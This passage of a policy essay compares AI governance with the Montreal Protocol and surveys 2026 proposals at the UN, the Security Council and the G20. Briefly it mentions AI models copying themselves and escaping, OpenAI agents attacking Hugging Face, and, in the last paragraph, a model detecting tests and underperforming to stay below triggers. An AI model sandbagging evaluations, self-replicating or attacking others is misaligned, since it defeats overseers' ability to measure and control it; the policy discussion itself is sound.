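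The negotiators had prepared for such news by requiring members to review the limits at least every four years, with help from expert panels on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and its costs. A large majority can tighten the limits on a chemical the protocol already covers, and the new limits then bind every member without further ratification. The first panels reported in 1989 that halving CFC use would not stop chlorine from building up. In London in June 1990, members agreed to end CFC use by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay to comply. In Copenhagen in November 1992, the richer countries brought their date forward to 1996.

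Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol. Global use of ozone-destroying chemicals has fallen by about 99%, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in advance on when to review the evidence and on a quick way to make decisions. They did not set triggers in the strict sense, which would have committed them to a particular cut after a particular finding. Agreeing only on a process is useful when nobody can predict the next important finding, but a review every four years would be much too slow for AI. An AI treaty could use triggers for dangers scientists can already measure and a yearly review for the rest.

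### Whether AI is like CFCs

The small number of refrigerant producers made the 1987 Montreal Protocol easier to agree. AI also has few leading developers, but thousands of users can copy a model over the internet within hours of its release, which is impossible with a refrigerant. An agreement among those developers would therefore have to deal with a dangerous ability before it appeared in a downloadable model.

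Substitutes for CFCs helped too, although most were not yet on sale. In 1986 Du Pont said that it could develop them in about five years if regulation created a market. A company that expected to sell them could gain from a ban. AI has no obvious equivalent, because the skill that makes an agent useful to a security engineer also makes it useful to a criminal. The nearest equivalent would be a way to train models that are just as capable but either lack the dangerous knowledge or can be reliably controlled. A company with such a method might want a rule requiring everyone to use it. This is a strong practical argument for research on safer designs.

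The costs of giving up CFCs were also small compared with the benefits. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and save it more than $3 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Barrett pointed out that, on these figures, the United States would have gained by cutting its own CFC use even if no other country had done the same. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, and the benefits a state would give up by holding back its best models could be enormous.

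Cheating on a CFC ban is easier to detect than secretly training a forbidden AI model, because CFCs leak into air that everyone can sample and training leaves no such trace. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Using air samples from South Korea and Japan, researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. Governments also had little military reason to keep using CFCs, whereas they may expect advanced AI to help them win wars.

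AI therefore has one of the helpful conditions and lacks most of the others. The ozone case is better evidence about the order of events (research, then modest limits, then tighter ones) than about how likely states are to agree.

### A framework convention for AI

The ozone agreements followed a pattern that lawyers call a framework convention, in which states first accept general duties and later specify them in separate protocols (Villalobos and Maas, 2024, *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*). Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) propose such a treaty for AI in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank.

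Cass-Beggs and colleagues list nine possible protocols, including ones on access to AI, sharing its profits, concentration of power, military use and public safety. States could sign each one separately, so a dispute about weapons would not hold up an agreement on safety. They suggest negotiating the safety protocol early, because the harm could be catastrophic and might be only a few years away. A core group of states could adopt it first, though it would eventually have to cover every country.

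Under the safety protocol, the rules for an AI system would depend on how dangerous it was:

| Risk to the world | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Each country decides for itself |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets common standards, such as outside testing and protection against theft |
| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may build and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may build it until the risk falls to a tolerable level |

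A commission of scientists would assess the risk of each type of system, and a council of governments would set the boundaries between risk levels. The scientists' rating would then determine which level's rules apply. An agency would write the licensing standards, approve the national bodies that test models, and monitor compliance. The joint laboratory would do safety research and build the systems that companies are not allowed to build. An adjudicator would settle disputes, and the council could impose sanctions.

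This division of labour is sensible, because scientists can estimate a risk but have no special authority to say how much risk everyone else should accept. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest that governments look at how much risk other industries tolerate. Nuclear plants, for example, typically have to keep the chance of severe damage to the reactor core below one in 10,000 a year. Where scientists disagree, regulators should use the most cautious reasonable estimate, which would also give developers a reason to improve the measurements.

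For AI, that advice alone could determine the outcome. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the worried group's estimate for an existential catastrophe works out at about 0.3% a year, or 30 times the nuclear limit, and the sceptics' at about a sixth of the limit. The comparison is rough, because these estimates are for AI as a whole and an existential catastrophe is far worse than a damaged reactor. But it suggests that, given the same evidence, a cautious council might prohibit most advanced systems while a sceptical one left them alone. A trigger that depends on a measured ability, as in the virus trial example, would make such different decisions less likely.

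Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that much of the technology for checking compliance isn't ready, and that states have strong incentives to stay out of institutions that would restrict them. The joint laboratory would also concentrate power, as MAGIC would, because no one else could run the most capable permitted systems.

### The call for red lines

On 22 September 2025, Maria Ressa told the UN General Assembly about the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter signed by more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates. The signatories urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce the agreement strongly. The organisers' examples included letting AI control nuclear weapons, building systems that copy themselves without permission, and using AI to impersonate people.

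With less than a month left, governments have no such agreement. The closest the United States and China have come is their understanding on military decisions.

A red line is simpler than the four-level system and easier to explain to voters, but it still needs a measurement. If governments forbid AI systems that copy themselves without permission, they have to decide whether a model breaks the rule when it copies itself during a laboratory test, when it is able to do so, or only when it escapes. If they choose the first option, they might punish the developers who test most carefully. Red lines are most useful where a breach is easy to recognise, for example if inspectors could see that a government had connected an AI system to its nuclear launch controls.

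### Where governments stood in 2026

More than 3,000 people attended the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. António Guterres told them that AI companies were experimenting on whole societies "without a plan, and without consent", quoted in UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*.

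The meeting's co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, produced a summary. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw agreement emerging: AI's promise for development, the gap between rich and poor countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. None of these limits what developers may build or sets out what to do if a model proves dangerous. This is not surprising for a first meeting of so many countries, many of which have more immediate worries about AI than catastrophe.

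On 23 September, France, which held the Security Council's presidency, convened the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke. Bengio asked for a licensing system for the most advanced AI (Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

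The heads of the competing companies took fairly similar positions. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways to verify compliance. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose company had been attacked by OpenAI's agents, wanted developers to share full records of what their agents do. He also warned against frightening stories about AI and against leaving control to a few companies.

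The governments disagreed more. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that France's foreign minister urged states to write common rules within the UN, and that Britain's foreign secretary called for safety measures, openness from companies and better protection against accidents. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on its own controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, and the Center on International Cooperation quotes him as warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States, Russia and China can each veto a Council resolution, so the Council is unlikely to adopt binding rules for now.

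Britain has since proposed an agreement through the G20, the group of large economies that it will chair in 2027. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage risks, and AI should serve the public and be kept from criminals. Burnham also offered other countries the AI Security Institute's help.

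Burnham was responding to a letter in which the institute said, while highly uncertain, that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to control them. The institute found "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham admitted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). But his government is putting the international agreement ahead of a British AI law (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)), so Britain could end up with neither if the G20 talks fail.

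The four guardrails are principles that don't specify which test result should make a government step in, or what it should then do. The institute has promised to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and these could fill part of the gap. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, but it works by consensus. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026), its members' most recent text on the subject, from September under the American presidency, is about industry and jobs. Its accompanying objectives are voluntary, and the compact lists companies and research institutions as their supporters.

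In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The Chinese government has emphasised helping poorer countries to use AI and coordinating national rules. It does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), but it is unclear how much oversight it would accept of its own leading models. Other governments may also hesitate to give the country with the second-strongest AI industry so much influence over the body that writes the rules.

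The American government has been the most consistent in its position. Kratsios said in New Delhi in February 2026 that it "totally" rejected global governance of AI (AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026)), and he had told the Security Council much the same in September 2025. The administration prefers to spread its standards by exporting American technology, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In September 2026 Donald Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with Xi Jinping's position.

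The United States does make exceptions for particular dangers. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June that the country was discussing joint responses to certain security threats with its allies, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The United States has also agreed on an incident channel with China. In his 2025 speech to the General Assembly, Trump promised to lead an effort to use AI to help enforce the ban on biological weapons.

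A trigger might fit this position better than a treaty organisation. The three governments in the virus example could each write the same trigger into their own law without taking orders from an international body. This would also meet Russia's demand that states decide on their own controls. But nobody would have the authority to settle a disagreement about the measurement, so the states would have to agree on the test in great detail beforehand.

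### Limits now or evidence first

People who want immediate limits point out how long agreements take. Talks on the ozone layer began in 1982, and the first limits took effect in 1989. Seven years is a very long time at AI's recent pace. Some decisions, such as letting a company publish a downloadable model, can't wait for proof because nobody can reverse them. Delay also makes agreement harder, since companies and armies come to depend on the systems that a later limit would take away.

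People who prefer to wait for evidence reply that early limits can target the wrong thing. Under its AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. Soon after lawmakers settled on that number, developers found they could also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer during use, so the size of the training run became a poorer guide to ability. Restrictions can also delay valuable discoveries. Amodei told the Security Council about a molecular mechanism, announced by his company, that might lead to new gene therapies. Helberg wants governments to see AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to drastic policies against speculative risks also applies here.

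These are good objections to a fixed limit, but they are weaker against a trigger, which requires no action until the evidence arrives. A government that doubts AI will ever help amateurs make viruses would give up very little by promising to act if a trial showed that it did. Refusing would suggest that the government expected the trial to show this, distrusted the testers or wanted to avoid committing itself. The objection about poor targeting still applies, and a yearly review would be the remedy.

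Triggers do not settle the dispute when the tests are unreliable. If a model detects that it is being tested and underperforms, the measured ratio stays below the trigger and no action follows. Those who fear this most want a cap on AI capabilities until testing improves, but they have to ask for it without evidence that any particular model is dangerous, so governments that insist on such evidence will refuse. Better tests would narrow this disagreement more than another summit would, and governments could fund them while they negotiate.
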